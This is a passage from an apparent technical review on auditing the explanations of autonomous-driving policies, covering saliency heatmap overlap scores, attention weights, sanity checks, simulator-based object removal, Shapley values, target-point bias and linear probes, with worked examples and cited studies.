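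Road scenes are predictable, since the car ahead is usually near the middle of the image. To check how much this affects the score, an auditor can compare each frame's objects with a heatmap from a different, randomly chosen frame. If the real heatmaps have a GTC of 0.40 and the swapped ones 0.35, most of the overlap comes from the usual layout of a street.

### Which objects belong in G?

Arras and colleagues designed their test to make G easy to choose. They rendered simple shapes on a plain grey surface and asked a network questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The answer depends on only one object, and the background contains no information. But for questions that involve counting or comparing objects, they found no unique choice of G, so they scored each heatmap against several versions of it.

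In traffic, which objects belong in G also depends on what the ego vehicle is doing. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) estimated how much objects at different positions around an intersection would affect the ego vehicle. The estimated effect varied with the vehicle's speed and with whether it was going to turn or go straight, and objects behind it had no effect. If G contains every visible vehicle, a policy's coverage falls when it correctly ignores a parked car across the street. The auditor can restrict G to objects that are on the planned path or about to cross it, but should fix that rule before looking at any heatmaps.

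### Scoring a driving policy

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, applied the Shared Interest measures to a camera policy in CARLA. They started from TCP, which predicts both a path and direct control commands from one front camera, and added a term to its training loss. The new term encourages the network's feature maps to respond to different parts of the image:

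L_div = − Σ over cells of maxₗ ŝₗ(cell)

Here ŝₗ is feature map l, rescaled so that its cells add up to at most 1. For two equally strong feature maps, the sum of the maxima is 1 if the maps are identical and 2 if they respond to entirely separate areas, so separate maps give a lower loss. Nothing in the term is specific to pedestrians or any other object. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn call the resulting policy DTCP.

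They made the heatmaps with EigenCAM, which extracts the dominant pattern from the image encoder's last layer. Like VisualBackProp, it doesn't use the steering or braking output. They then compared the heatmaps with the boxes of pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights in four towns. The ranges below cover the four town averages:

| Measure | TCP | DTCP |
|---|---|---|
| GTC, all boxed objects | 0.06–0.09 | 0.27–0.33 |
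| SC, all boxed objects | 0.01–0.02 | 0.01–0.02 |
| IoU, all boxed objects | 0.01–0.02 | 0.01–0.02 |
| IoU with the road surface | 0.01–0.02 | 0.30–0.41 |

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn conclude from the higher GTC that DTCP focuses more on the objects that matter for driving. A simpler explanation is that the salient region S grew. GTC divided by SC equals |S|/|G|, and in the first town this ratio rose from 0.09/0.02 = 4.5 to 0.30/0.02 = 15. Rounding and averaging make the estimate rough, but Mirzaie and Rosenhahn's road figures also support this explanation, because an IoU of 0.30 with the road requires S to be at least 30% as large as the road.

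SC and the lift stayed about the same, so the figures show no clear improvement after correction for size. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn attribute the flat SC to the small size of the objects and the policy's use of features outside the boxes. That is plausible, but scoring random regions as large as DTCP's would show how much of the coverage comes from size alone.

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn also correlated total saliency with the steering commands. The correlations for the policy's two branches were +0.12 and +0.19 with DTCP, and −0.22 and −0.06 with TCP. They treat the positive sign as evidence of attention to driving cues. But steering has opposite signs for left and right, so a positive correlation isn't better evidence of this than a negative one.

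DTCP did drive better than TCP. On one set of test routes, its driving score was 61.9, against 53.1 for TCP. Red-light violations fell from 0.04 to 0.01 per kilometre, but stop-sign violations rose from 0.09 to 0.14. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn think TCP often met the simulator's stop-sign rule by accident, because it drove more slowly. On the secret routes of CARLA's older public leaderboard, DTCP scored 70.7 and their own reproduction of TCP scored 58.6.

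The gain on the first set of routes is probably somewhat overstated, because the weight of the new loss term was chosen using those same routes. Of the six weights tried, only two beat TCP's score of 53.1. The chosen weight scored 60.4 in that trial, and one ten times larger scored 44.0. The leaderboard result doesn't have this problem.

Better driving also doesn't show that the policy attends more to the boxed objects. On the leaderboard, collisions with fixed objects fell from 0.28 to 0.06 per kilometre and cases of getting stuck fell from 0.30 to 0.10, but collisions with vehicles rose from 0.11 to 0.14. If closer attention to vehicles had caused the improvement, we would expect fewer collisions with them.

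### Training the attention directly

Porres, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models*, trained a policy to place its attention on chosen objects. They used CIL++, which drives from three cameras and contains a transformer. CARLA's semantic and depth images supplied masks of vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights, signs, lane markings and road borders within 20 or 40 metres. A new loss term compares the mask M with the attention A in the transformer's last layer, after scaling both to sum to one over all image patches. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the term is:

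L_att = Σⱼ Mⱼ log( Mⱼ / Aⱼ )

Suppose the mask splits its total equally between a pedestrian's patch and a lane line's patch, but the policy gives them 10% and 40% of its attention. The loss is 0.5 × log 5 + 0.5 × log 1.25 = 0.92. It reaches zero only when each patch gets 50% and the rest of the image gets none. The target is also proportional to area, so a parked lorry that fills 20 patches has 20 times the target attention of a pedestrian who fills one.

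The policy needs the masks only during training. Guidance improved its driving, which is useful whatever the heatmaps look like. With 14 hours of training data from one town, guidance raised the share of completed routes in a second town from 41% to 79%, or to 71% when the masks contained simulated errors. With 55 hours of data from six towns, guidance hardly changed the share of completed routes (70% without it, 73% with it), but it raised the driving score from 36 to 58 because the policy committed fewer infractions.

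There is much less evidence about the maps themselves, because Porres and colleagues judged only a few examples by eye. In one example, both the guided and the unguided policy correctly brake for a pedestrian, but only the guided policy's attention map is easy to interpret, so a policy can evidently brake correctly without a readable map.

### Does this training weaken the map as evidence?

Guidance makes a heatmap weaker evidence, because a policy trained with it will tend to produce convincing maps whether or not it uses the highlighted objects. Suppose that, without guidance, the heatmaps highlight pedestrians for 90% of policies that respond to them and 30% of policies that don't. Seeing such a heatmap then triples the odds that a policy responds to pedestrians. If guidance raises the two figures to 95% and 90%, the same heatmap multiplies the odds by only 1.06. The percentages are invented,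 but any training that makes both kinds of policy produce the same heatmap will have this effect.

CIL++ can also satisfy the loss without relying on the highlighted patches. The loss applies only to the average attention in one layer. Information can bypass that layer's attention, and the final output averages the features of all patches, including those with little attention. The network could therefore highlight a pedestrian in that layer but brake because of something encoded elsewhere.

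Training with guidance improved the driving as well as changing the heatmaps, which is good evidence that it taught the network something useful about where objects are. But the improvement doesn't show that the pedestrian highlighted in a particular frame caused the braking in that frame.

Auditors can get stronger evidence from a measure that the training didn't target. They could make an occlusion map of the guided policy, or test the policy on an object that was never in the masks, such as a fallen tree. DTCP's heatmaps have a milder form of the problem. Its loss rewards feature maps for spreading out, and a heatmap made from those features is likely to cover more objects for that reason alone.

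### What a reward does to attention

Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, studied policies whose training didn't set any target for attention. They compared three policies with the same architecture and training data in the log-replay simulator V-Max. Reinforcement learning trained each policy on a different reward:

- **Basic** subtracts 1 for a collision, for leaving the road and for running a red light.
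- **Minimal** also subtracts 0.2 for leaving the route and adds 0.2 for progress along it.
- **Complete** further adds 0.2 for comfort, subtracts 0.1 for speeding, and subtracts up to 0.2 as the time to a possible collision falls from 1.5 seconds to zero.

The policies had nearly the same accuracy on test scenes, at 96.7%, 97.3% and 97.4%, so an auditor who saw only these scores would have little reason to think the policies differ.

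Each policy receives 280 input elements. Of these, 200 are points on the road, 40 describe the eight nearest road users at five moments, 25 describe traffic lights, 10 mark the route and 5 describe the ego vehicle. Benabdelouahad and colleagues took the attention weights from the first layer that reads these elements and added them up by category. They compared the share for other road users with a measure of collision risk:

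R = 1 − TTC / 3, limited to values between 0 and 1

Time to collision (TTC) is the shortest time, in seconds, before a collision if everyone keeps their current velocity. A TTC of 1.5 seconds gives a risk of 0.5.

In 31 of the complete policy's 50 drives, risk varied enough to calculate a rank correlation between risk and attention to other road users. The average correlation within these drives was 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.44), so attention tended to rise with risk, though the link was modest. Controlling for the number of road users hardly changed the correlation.

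Pooling the moments from all 50 drives gave a correlation of only 0.09. Pooling can hide a pattern that holds within each drive. In an invented example, risk rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and attention from 3% to 5% on a busy street, while on a quiet road risk rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and attention from 6% to 8%. The rank correlation is +1 within each drive but −0.6 across all four moments, because attention is higher throughout the quiet drive. Some of the difference between the study's pooled and within-drive figures also comes from 19 drives with little variation in risk, which only the pooled figure includes.

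The rewards also went along with large differences in what the policies attended to. The last column divides the complete policy's attention by the category's share of the input, which corrects for size in the same way as lift:

| Category | Share of input | Basic | Minimal | Complete | Complete, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route | 3.6% | 7.1% | 33.5% | 16.4% | 4.6 |
| Road points | 71.4% | 63.2% | 42.7% | 52.1% | 0.73 |
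| Other road users | 14.3% | not reported | 4.2% | 5.6% | 0.39 |

The basic policy, which got no reward for following the route, unsurprisingly gave the route the least attention. But attention to the route doesn't depend only on the navigation reward. The minimal and complete policies had the same navigation terms, yet the complete policy gave the route half as much attention as the minimal policy did. Because attention weights sum to one, more attention to one category means less in total for the others.

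In the corrected figures, the complete policy also appears to give other road users less attention. Benabdelouahad and colleagues report that in one dangerous scene, each element for another road user received five to eight times as much attention as a road point. Averaged over all drives, however, each such element received about half as much as a road point. Even in the 16 drives where attention followed risk most closely, other road users' share of attention rose only from 3.9% to 6.8% when risk was high, still less than half their share of the input.

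Benabdelouahad and colleagues also argue that the penalty for short times to collision made the complete policy more vigilant when nothing was wrong. In calm phases, it gave other road users more attention than the minimal policy did in 16 of 26 drives. The average increase was 151%, counting only those 16 drives. A fair coin would come up heads at least 16 times in 26 tosses about 16% of the time, so this evidence is weak.

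The study has three further limits:

- The attention analysis uses one training run per reward, all with the same random seed. Using the same seed doesn't remove the effect of chance, because training takes a different course as soon as the rewards differ. Several runs with the same reward would show how much attention varies anyway.
- The basic policy's figures come from only three drives, two of which ended early in a crash. Its 7.1% is therefore a rough figure.
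- Each policy steered its own car, so the policies met different situations even in the same scenario. An auditor could feed identical recorded moments to all three and compare the weights directly.

Benabdelouahad and colleagues claim that the reward shapes the policies' attention, but they don't claim that attention explains the policies' decisions. For an auditor, the most useful result is that policies with nearly equal scores can distribute their attention very differently.

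### Plausible or faithful?

Overlap scores measure plausibility, which is how well a heatmap agrees with what a person thinks should matter. They don't measure faithfulness, which is how well the heatmap agrees with what determined the policy's output. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) makes this distinction for the pointing game, since a detector may use pixels outside an object's box to find the object. Boggust and colleagues point out that boxes don't always match human reasoning either. A person may need to see the ice rink to recognise a small black disc as a hockey puck.

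People aren't very good at judging plausibility by eye either. In *From Scene to Object* (2026), 20 participants saw heatmaps on road scenes and judged whether each came from real human gaze. They recognised real gaze maps only 56% of the time and found network-generated maps more convincing than the real ones.

Suppose a policy brakes at a crossing because of the painted stripes and would do the same if nobody were there. If a pedestrian is standing on the kerb, a faithful heatmap highlights only the stripes, so its GTC for the pedestrian is zero. Another heatmap method highlights every person in view, whatever the policy does, and gets a GTC of 1. An auditor who chose between the methods by GTC would pick the second one and might approve a policy that doesn't brake for pedestrians away from painted crossings.

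## Did the highlighted object cause the driving decision?

To find out whether a highlighted object caused a driving decision, an auditor has to change the object and see whether the policy's action changes. A heatmap can suggest which object to change, but it doesn't show what the policy would do without that object. The early evidence for this caution comes from networks that classify text and images or play video games, and tests on driving models have since added to it.

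### The dispute over attention weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied networks that classify texts and answer questions about them. They deleted one word at a time, measured how much the output changed, and compared the ranking of the words by this change with their ranking by attention weight. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For recurrent networks, which process a text word by word, the average τ ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 across datasets. Agreement between attention weights and gradients was similarly weak.

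Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights directly. One network rated a film review as negative and gave the word "waste" a high weight. When they moved the attention to other words, such as "was", the output stayed at 0.01. The same prediction therefore had two very different heatmaps, and they concluded that neither could be taken to show the reason for it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the second experiment. Jain and Wallace had set new weights by hand for each text, bypassing the part of the network that computes them, so they hadn't shown that a trained network would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be one explanation without being the only one.

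"Attention is not not Explanation" tested whether learned attention weights contain useful information by giving them to a simpler network that processes each word separately. On hospital notes about diabetes, this network reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.753 with the learned weights and 0.404 with equal weights. It reached 0.503 with weights from another network, which was trained to make similar predictions while attending differently. But on notes about anaemia, those alternative weights worked as well as the originals.

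In another of their tests, which is easy to apply to a driving policy, they fixed all attention weights at the same value and retrained the network. On some datasets, it performed almost as well as before, so attention was of little use for explaining its predictions. Attention can also be made misleading on purpose. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) describes a method that trains networks to give chosen words little attention while still relying on them.

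These results are from small text networks, but a much larger test on a driving policy came to a similar conclusion. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, used PlanT 2.0, a transformer that receives road users as a list of boxes. In more than 80,000 CARLA scenes, they removed each object in turn and measured its relevance:

R = max( Δv / 2.0 m/s, ADE / 1.5 m )

Here Δv is the change in planned speed and ADE is the average distance between the two planned paths. An object counted as relevant if R was above 1. The two constants are noise floors, which Lusvarghi and Gozalvez found by shuffling the list of objects. Worryingly, shuffling alone changed the planned speed by more than 2 metres per second in 1% of cases.

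They then added up each object's attention over all layers and heads, ranked the objects by this total, and flagged those above the first sharp drop. The table shows how well this worked, but each column uses the setting that was best for that measure, so no single setting achieved all these figures.

| Scene | Relevant objects flagged, if there was one | Relevant objects flagged, if there were two | Flagged objects that were relevant, if one was flagged |
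|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road, one lane each way | 98.3% | no such scenes | 27.9% |
| Straight road, several lanes each way | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| Intersection, one lane each way | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Intersection, several lanes each way | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

PlanT 2.0's attention went mostly to the vehicle directly ahead, possibly because the expert it imitates sets its speed by that vehicle. In one intersection scene, the method flagged a car ahead that was already leaving and missed another that was crossing the ego vehicle's path.

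The last column probably makes attention look somewhat worse than it is. An object that changed the planned speed by 1.5 metres per second counted as irrelevant. If two pedestrians were on the same crossing and the policy would have stopped for either one alone, both also counted as irrelevant, because removing one left the other in place. Even so, an auditor shouldn't assume that a vehicle highlighted in such a map caused the braking.

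### Randomised networks and altered games

A heatmap of a trained policy should look different from a heatmap of an untrained one. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this on image classifiers by replacing the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced nearly the same maps however much of the network was random, and those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no training.

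With integrated gradients, the positive and negative scores swapped almost at random, but the outline of a bird in the image stayed visible. Someone judging by eye could easily have mistaken the map for a valid explanation. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, and some maps still highlighted sensible parts of the image.

VisualBackProp, the method used to make the PilotNet maps, would fail the first part of this test because it does not use the layers that turn features into steering.

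*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task can confound these results. On tasks designed to test this, guided and plain backpropagation did equally well. Running the check on the driving policy itself is therefore better than relying on a method's results on photographs of birds. Passing the check is also a low standard, since a map can depend on the policy's weights and still highlight the wrong object.

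Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined explanations of agents that learned Atari games by reinforcement learning. They found 46 claims in 11 papers that used heatmaps to explain an agent's behaviour, only three of which had further experimental evidence. They then tested such claims by changing the state of the game and having the game render the new image.

In Breakout, players bounce a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Atrey and colleagues tested a popular claim that agents learn to aim at gaps in the wall of bricks. Heatmaps were bright around a gap, which seemed to confirm the claim. But when they moved the wall sideways, the bright area didn't simply move with the gap, so the brightness around the gap depended on where the gap was.

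In Amidar, a maze game, the heatmaps often highlighted the displayed score as brightly as the player's figure. Changing the score in different ways harmed the agent's play to different degrees but hardly changed the heatmaps, so they didn't show how the agent used the score. Atrey and colleagues recommend using heatmaps to form hypotheses, then testing them by experiment. An auditor can copy the Breakout test by moving a pedestrian from the right kerb to the left and checking whether the bright spot moves too and the car still brakes.

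### Deletion and insertion tests

Deletion and insertion tests measure the faithfulness of a whole heatmap. In a deletion test, the auditor masks pixels in order from highest score to lowest and runs the policy after each step. If the heatmap is faithful, the output should change quickly. An insertion test starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. With a faithful heatmap, the output should quickly return to its original value.

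Suppose a policy's braking output is 0.80, and the auditor masks a fifth of the image at each step:

| Share masked | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap order | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Random order | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

The area under the curve is 0.32 for the heatmap order and 0.57 for the random order, so the pixels highlighted in the heatmap matter more than random ones.

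The policy never trained on images with grey holes in them, so if braking falls after the auditor masks a pedestrian, the pedestrian may have mattered, or the policy may just respond unpredictably to such images. The mask's shape also matters. Goldshmidt (2025) points out in *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* that a mask that follows an object's outline leaves a silhouette that a network can still recognise. A rectangular mask hides the silhouette but may also cover part of the next object.

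In a deletion test on a 13-frame sequence, *SPHINX* (2026) masked the image regions where its heatmaps were brightest and reran the driving policy. It took the results as strong evidence that the heatmaps were faithful. But 13 frames is a very small sample, and masking a large part of any road image may disturb the steering. An auditor who repeats the test should also mask regions of the same size elsewhere in the image and compare the effects.

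### Removing the object in the simulator

A simulator avoids the grey hole, because the auditor can delete the pedestrian and have the scene drawn again. The new image shows the road behind the pedestrian, and the pedestrian's shadow has gone as well. A paired experiment then compares the policy's response to the two versions:

1. Drive the scene once, save the recording and the random seed, and choose the frame to explain, for example the one just before braking begins.
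2. Load the same scene without the pedestrian. Move the ego vehicle and all other road users along their recorded paths up to that frame, while the policy receives the new images but doesn't control the car. This also removes the pedestrian from any earlier frames or memory that the policy uses.
3. Check the simulator's records to confirm that nothing else has changed.
4. Freeze the frame and compare the policy's planned speed, path or braking in the two versions.
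5. Repeat the unchanged scene to measure the noise, and remove something harmless of a similar size, such as a litter bin, as a control.
6. Let the policy drive on from the frozen frame in both versions, and record whether the car brakes and how close it comes to other road users.

Deleting an object can change more of the scene than the auditor intended, which Atrey and colleagues call a "fat-hand" intervention. If the pedestrian was hiding a cyclist, deleting the pedestrian reveals the cyclist, and the policy may brake just as it did before. The auditor could delete the cyclist from both versions of the scene or replace the pedestrian with a post of the same size.

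The comparison is cleanest at the frozen frame, where only the pedestrian differs. Once the policy drives on, the two runs diverge. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared only when the pedestrian is there. After two seconds, the braking car has covered 14 metres and slowed to 4 metres per second, while the other has covered 20 metres and is still moving at 10. The policy now receives different images and speeds in the two runs, and other drivers may have reacted differently too.

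The two full drives show how the pedestrian's presence affected the overall outcome. To explain a later action, however, the auditor has to freeze that frame and start a new pair. If the faster car later brakes for a traffic light, for example, that doesn't mean the pedestrian had been preventing the policy from braking for lights.

### Counting the runs

In an invented experiment, an auditor repeats such a pair with 50 random seeds. The car brakes in 48 of 50 runs with the pedestrian and in 30 of 50 without:

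48/50 − 30/50 = 96% − 60% = 36 percentage points

The pedestrian's presence therefore accounts for 36 percentage points of the braking rate in this scene. An auditor who ran only the first version might have attributed all 48 cases to the pedestrian, especially if the heatmap was bright on the pedestrian every time.

Fifty pairs leave a fair amount of uncertainty. Suppose the car braked in both versions for 29 seeds, only with the pedestrian present for 19, only with the pedestrian absent for one, and in neither version for one. The braking rate is then 36 points higher with the pedestrian present, with a standard error of √(20 − 18²/50) / 50 = 7.4 points, where 20 is the number of pairs with different outcomes and 18 is 19 − 1. The 95% interval runs from about 22 to 50 points.

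The car's braking in 30 runs without a pedestrian also needs an explanation. Suppose the auditor suspects the painted crossing and repeats the experiment without the stripes:

| | With stripes | Without stripes |
|---|---|---|
| With pedestrian | 48 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Without pedestrian | 30 of 50 | 3 of 50 |

When the stripes are absent, adding the pedestrian raises the braking rate by 84 percentage points. The first experiment found an increase of only 36 points because the stripes alone were often enough to make the car brake. Removing one thing at a time understates its effect when effects overlap, as also happens with occlusion maps.

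### Sharing the effect between objects

Shapley values, a method from game theory, deal with this overlap by averaging an object's effect over every combination of the other objects. With n objects, the value of object i is:

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

S is any set of the other objects, and v is the output when only the objects in S are present. With two objects, each possible S has a weight of one half. The pedestrian's value is (36 + 84) / 2 = 60 points. Adding the stripes raises the braking rate by 6 points when the pedestrian is present and by 54 when not, so their value is (6 + 54) / 2 = 30 points. The two values add up to 90 points, the difference in braking rate between a scene with both objects and a scene with neither.

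Goldshmidt's PixelSHAP applies this idea to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It masks combinations of objects and measures how similar each new answer is to the original. Testing every combination would take too long (with 15 objects there are 32,768), so it masks each object once and then tests a sample of the combinations.

Goldshmidt tested PixelSHAP on everyday photographs. GPT-4o wrote a question about one object in each photograph, and Goldshmidt treated that object as the one PixelSHAP should rank first. PixelSHAP did so in 67.5% of cases when explaining Gemini 2.0 Flash, 60.6% for GPT-4o and 49.8% for the smaller LLaVA. Always choosing the object nearest the centre would have been right in 37.5% of cases. These figures mostly measure plausibility, because Goldshmidt assumed that each model based its answer on the object in the question.

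A follow-up, *Understanding What Vision-Language Models See in Traffic* (2025), applied PixelSHAP to road scenes. For a driving policy, though, changes in the planned path matter more than changes in a written answer, and Cercola and colleagues found that the path and the answer do not always change together.

Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, measured the path directly. They took 210 front-camera images from nuScenes, a set of real recordings from Boston and Singapore, and removed one object at a time with an image generator that filled the hole with plausible background. They then gave the 3,062 edited images to Alpamayo 1, an earlier version of the NVIDIA model that Cercola and colleagues tested. Because the model samples several possible paths at random, they averaged the samples before comparing:

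AD = average over all moments t of the distance between the mean path with the object and the mean path without it

Removing a bus shifted the path by 0.66 metres on average, compared with 0.51 metres for a truck, 0.48 for a traffic light, 0.46 for a person and 0.35 for a car. Red lights had a larger effect than green ones (0.76 against 0.23 metres), though the colour was clear for only 119 of the 531 lights.

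The results for single objects were much less stable. Panda and colleagues ran the test with three random seeds, and only 5.7% of objects kept the same rank within their scene. Of the objects in the top three, 39.7% stayed there. If the rankings were random, 21% of the top three would stay there from one run to the next, assuming 14 objects per scene, which is roughly the average. The rankings therefore contain some information but not much, and in one scene the object ranked most influential was a tennis racket.

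Panda and colleagues conclude that the model rarely relies on one object and instead combines cues from the whole scene. That may be true, but random sampling would also make the rankings unstable. In 49.3% of removals, the model's best path moved closer to the human driver's, which is roughly what random shifts would do. The researchers also found that the part of the model that generates the path magnified small differences in its input, typically by a factor of 50 to 100.

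Tiny flaws in the edited images could therefore also shift the path. Larger objects had larger effects, but removing them also required the generator to fill in more background. To check how much of the effect comes from removing the object, an auditor could run the unedited image with several seeds, as Lusvarghi and Gozalvez did with shuffled lists, and have the generator redraw a patch of empty road.

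The model also received only a single still image, with all other cameras blanked out, although it normally uses several cameras and a short history. The rankings may be different when earlier frames show the model which cars are moving.

### Removing a whole input

The same approach works for entire inputs, such as the route or the traffic-light state. An earlier study, Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, built a policy for CARLA that uses cameras, lidar and several kinds of ground truth from the simulator. The network combines the sensor data into a feature map of the surroundings seen from above. They set one input at a time to zero and let the policy drive:

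| Input set to zero | Driving score | Route completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3 | 99.3% |
| Lane-level route | 20.6 | 29.0% |
| Target point | 32.6 | 47.5% |
| Traffic-light state | 49.7 | 81.6% |
| Feature map from cameras and lidar | 51.7 | 80.8% |
| Current speed | 88.6 | 93.4% |
| Road map | 94.6 | 99.8% |
| List of obstacles | 94.9 | 98.4% |
| Navigation command | 96.6 | 99.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the map, the command, the stop signs and the obstacles are insignificant for the final plan. Their result doesn't establish this for the obstacles, because the feature map also contains information about them. The policy may use the obstacle list when it's available and manage without it when it isn't. As with the pedestrian and the stripes, only removing both sources would settle the question. Small differences in the table may also be noise, since the score rose slightly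 without the command.

They also changed some inputs to false values, which can reveal more than removing them. When they changed a green light to red in the input, the car stopped before the line. When they fixed the speed reading at zero, the car crept forward as if it were just setting off. When they fixed it at 10 metres per second, the car sped up but still avoided obstacles.

Changing only the route or only the target point had little effect on where the car went. When both changed together, the car followed them, even in the wrong direction or towards the edge of the road.

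### Steering by the target points

This last result is an example of target-point bias, the shortcut of steering towards target points even when they lie off the road. In CARLA, these points can be hundreds of metres apart. They normally lie in the correct lane, so a policy that has drifted to the side can get back by steering towards the next point. In an ordinary test, this looks like a skilful recovery even if the policy hasn't recognised the lane.

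It stops working when the next point is far away or in the wrong place. For example, if the road bends before the next point, a straight line to it may cut across the pavement.

A paired experiment can expose a policy's bias towards the target point using a single frozen image. The auditor moves the target point 3 metres to the right, from the lane onto the pavement, and compares the planned paths before and after. If the path shifts 2.4 metres to the right at the target point's distance from the car, it has moved 80% as far as the point, and the policy is largely ignoring the kerb. The auditor has to move the point to a place where the car is not allowed to drive, because following it into another permitted lane could be the right response.

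One fix would be to leave the points out, but then the policy has no information about which way to turn at a fork. If half the human drivers in the training data went left and half went right, a network trained to minimise its average error may plan a path between the two roads. KE:SAI's 2026 policy instead uses a diffusion planner, which can learn both paths and output one.

KE:SAI adds the target points only after fixing the part of the network that processes images. It also drops each of the three points with a probability of 91%, so about 75% of the training examples (0.91³) contain none. The policy therefore has to keep driving by what the camera shows and can use the points mainly to choose between roads. With the same amount of computing, adding the points last worked better than supplying them from the start.

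PlanT 2.0 (2025) receives a route of 20 points spaced one metre apart. The policy no longer has to infer the road's course between distant points, but it can copy the route, so an auditor should still test what it does when the route leaves the road.

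## What does the policy encode that a heatmap cannot show?

A heatmap can't show what the network has computed about an object, such as its distance, its speed or where it will be in two seconds. Suppose a heatmap is bright on a cyclist ahead, but the car doesn't slow down. The network may have estimated the cyclist's speed at 9 metres per second when it was really 4, and the heatmap could have looked the same with a correct estimate. If the network makes such estimates at all, they are in its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next.

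Auditors have two main tools for reading activations. A linear probe tests for one property that the auditor chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder splits the activations into many features, and the auditor then has to work out what each one represents.

### Linear probes

Simulators make probing cheap because they supply the labels. To find out whether a policy encodes the distance to the car ahead, the auditor runs it on several thousand frames, saves the activation vector h of one layer for each frame, and looks up the true distance y in the simulator's records. The probe is a weighted sum of the activations:

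ŷ = w · h + b

The auditor fits w and b on some of the drives, keeping the policy's weights fixed, and tests the probe on the remaining drives. The usual score is R², the share of the variation in y that the probe accounts for. If the true distances have a standard deviation of 15 metres and the probe's errors have a standard deviation of 3 metres, R² is 1 − 3²/15² = 0.96. For a yes-or-no property, such as whether the light is red, the probe is a classifier that uses the same kind of weighted sum.

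The probe is deliberately simple because a large network trained on h might compute the distance from scattered clues, so its success would reveal little about the policy. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) fits both a linear probe and a small network, and uses the gap between their R² values to measure how nonlinearly the information is encoded. It also fits both to random vectors, to check that the procedure doesn't produce a high R² when there is no information to find.

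Training and test frames have to come from different drives because frames taken a tenth of a second apart are almost identical. *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026), which looks for speed information in driving vision-language models, also keeps its training and test data separate.

### What a probe has to beat

A probe can be accurate simply because the answer was already in the input. Suppose a planner receives a list of road users with their positions and velocities. A car's position one second from now is roughly its current position plus its velocity, which is a weighted sum of the raw input. If a probe recovers this position from the planner's activations, it shows only that the network has kept the information it was given. The auditor should therefore fit a second probe to the raw input and report the difference in accuracy.

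Raw pixels are too weak a baseline for a camera policy because a weighted sum of pixels predicts very little. An untrained copy of the same network is a fairer baseline.

In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) show how much a baseline can change the case for looking inside a policy. They trained a small network on the internal planning features of VAD, an end-to-end policy, to predict when its path would be off by more than 2 metres on average. The network reached an area under the curve of 0.868, but a monitor that received only the car's own state, the navigation command and the planned path, 24 numbers in all, reached 0.924. Adding the 512 internal features to those 24 numbers gave no statistically clear improvement.

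That comparison is partly circular, because the planned path is used to compute the error. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with other failures, such as coming too close to another road user, and again found no clear gain. Their result is about predicting failure, so an auditor who wants to know why a policy failed may still need the internal features.

### Encoded but unused

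Information can be present in a layer without affecting the output. In a toy example, a layer has two activations, h₁ and h₂, and the planner computes braking as 2h₁. If h₂ holds the exact distance to a pedestrian, a probe can recover that distance perfectly, even though h₂ has no effect on braking.

Cercola and colleagues found something similar in Alpamayo 1.5, where a probe detected an obstacle almost perfectly while the planned paths still ran into it. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) found it in models that answer questions about traffic scenes, in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*. They rendered sets of CARLA images that were identical except for one property, such as whether a pedestrian was present or which way an object faced, and probed every layer of six small models.

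An object's presence was easy to decode from the middle of the image encoder to the last layer, though less so as the object got further away. The activations had no clear direction for which way an object faced. When a model gave a wrong answer, Theodoridis and colleagues called it a perceptual failure if the probe also failed, and a cognitive failure if the probe succeeded. The perceptual label may be wrong, because the network could still encode the property in a more complicated form that a linear probe misses.

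To test whether a policy uses the information a probe decodes, the auditor has to change that information. Adding a multiple of the probe's direction w to the activations changes the encoded distance, and the rest of the network then computes a new plan. A large change may produce activations unlike any that occurred in training, much as the grey rectangle in an occlusion map may produce an image unlike the training images. The auditor should therefore also add a random vector of the same length and compare the two effects on the plan.

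### Do policies predict other vehicles?

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied all of this to policies that receive road users as a list. They trained one policy by imitation and another by reinforcement learning on recorded Waymo traffic, leaving out scenes with traffic lights or overpasses. They also tested SMART, an existing model that predicts the paths of many vehicles at once.

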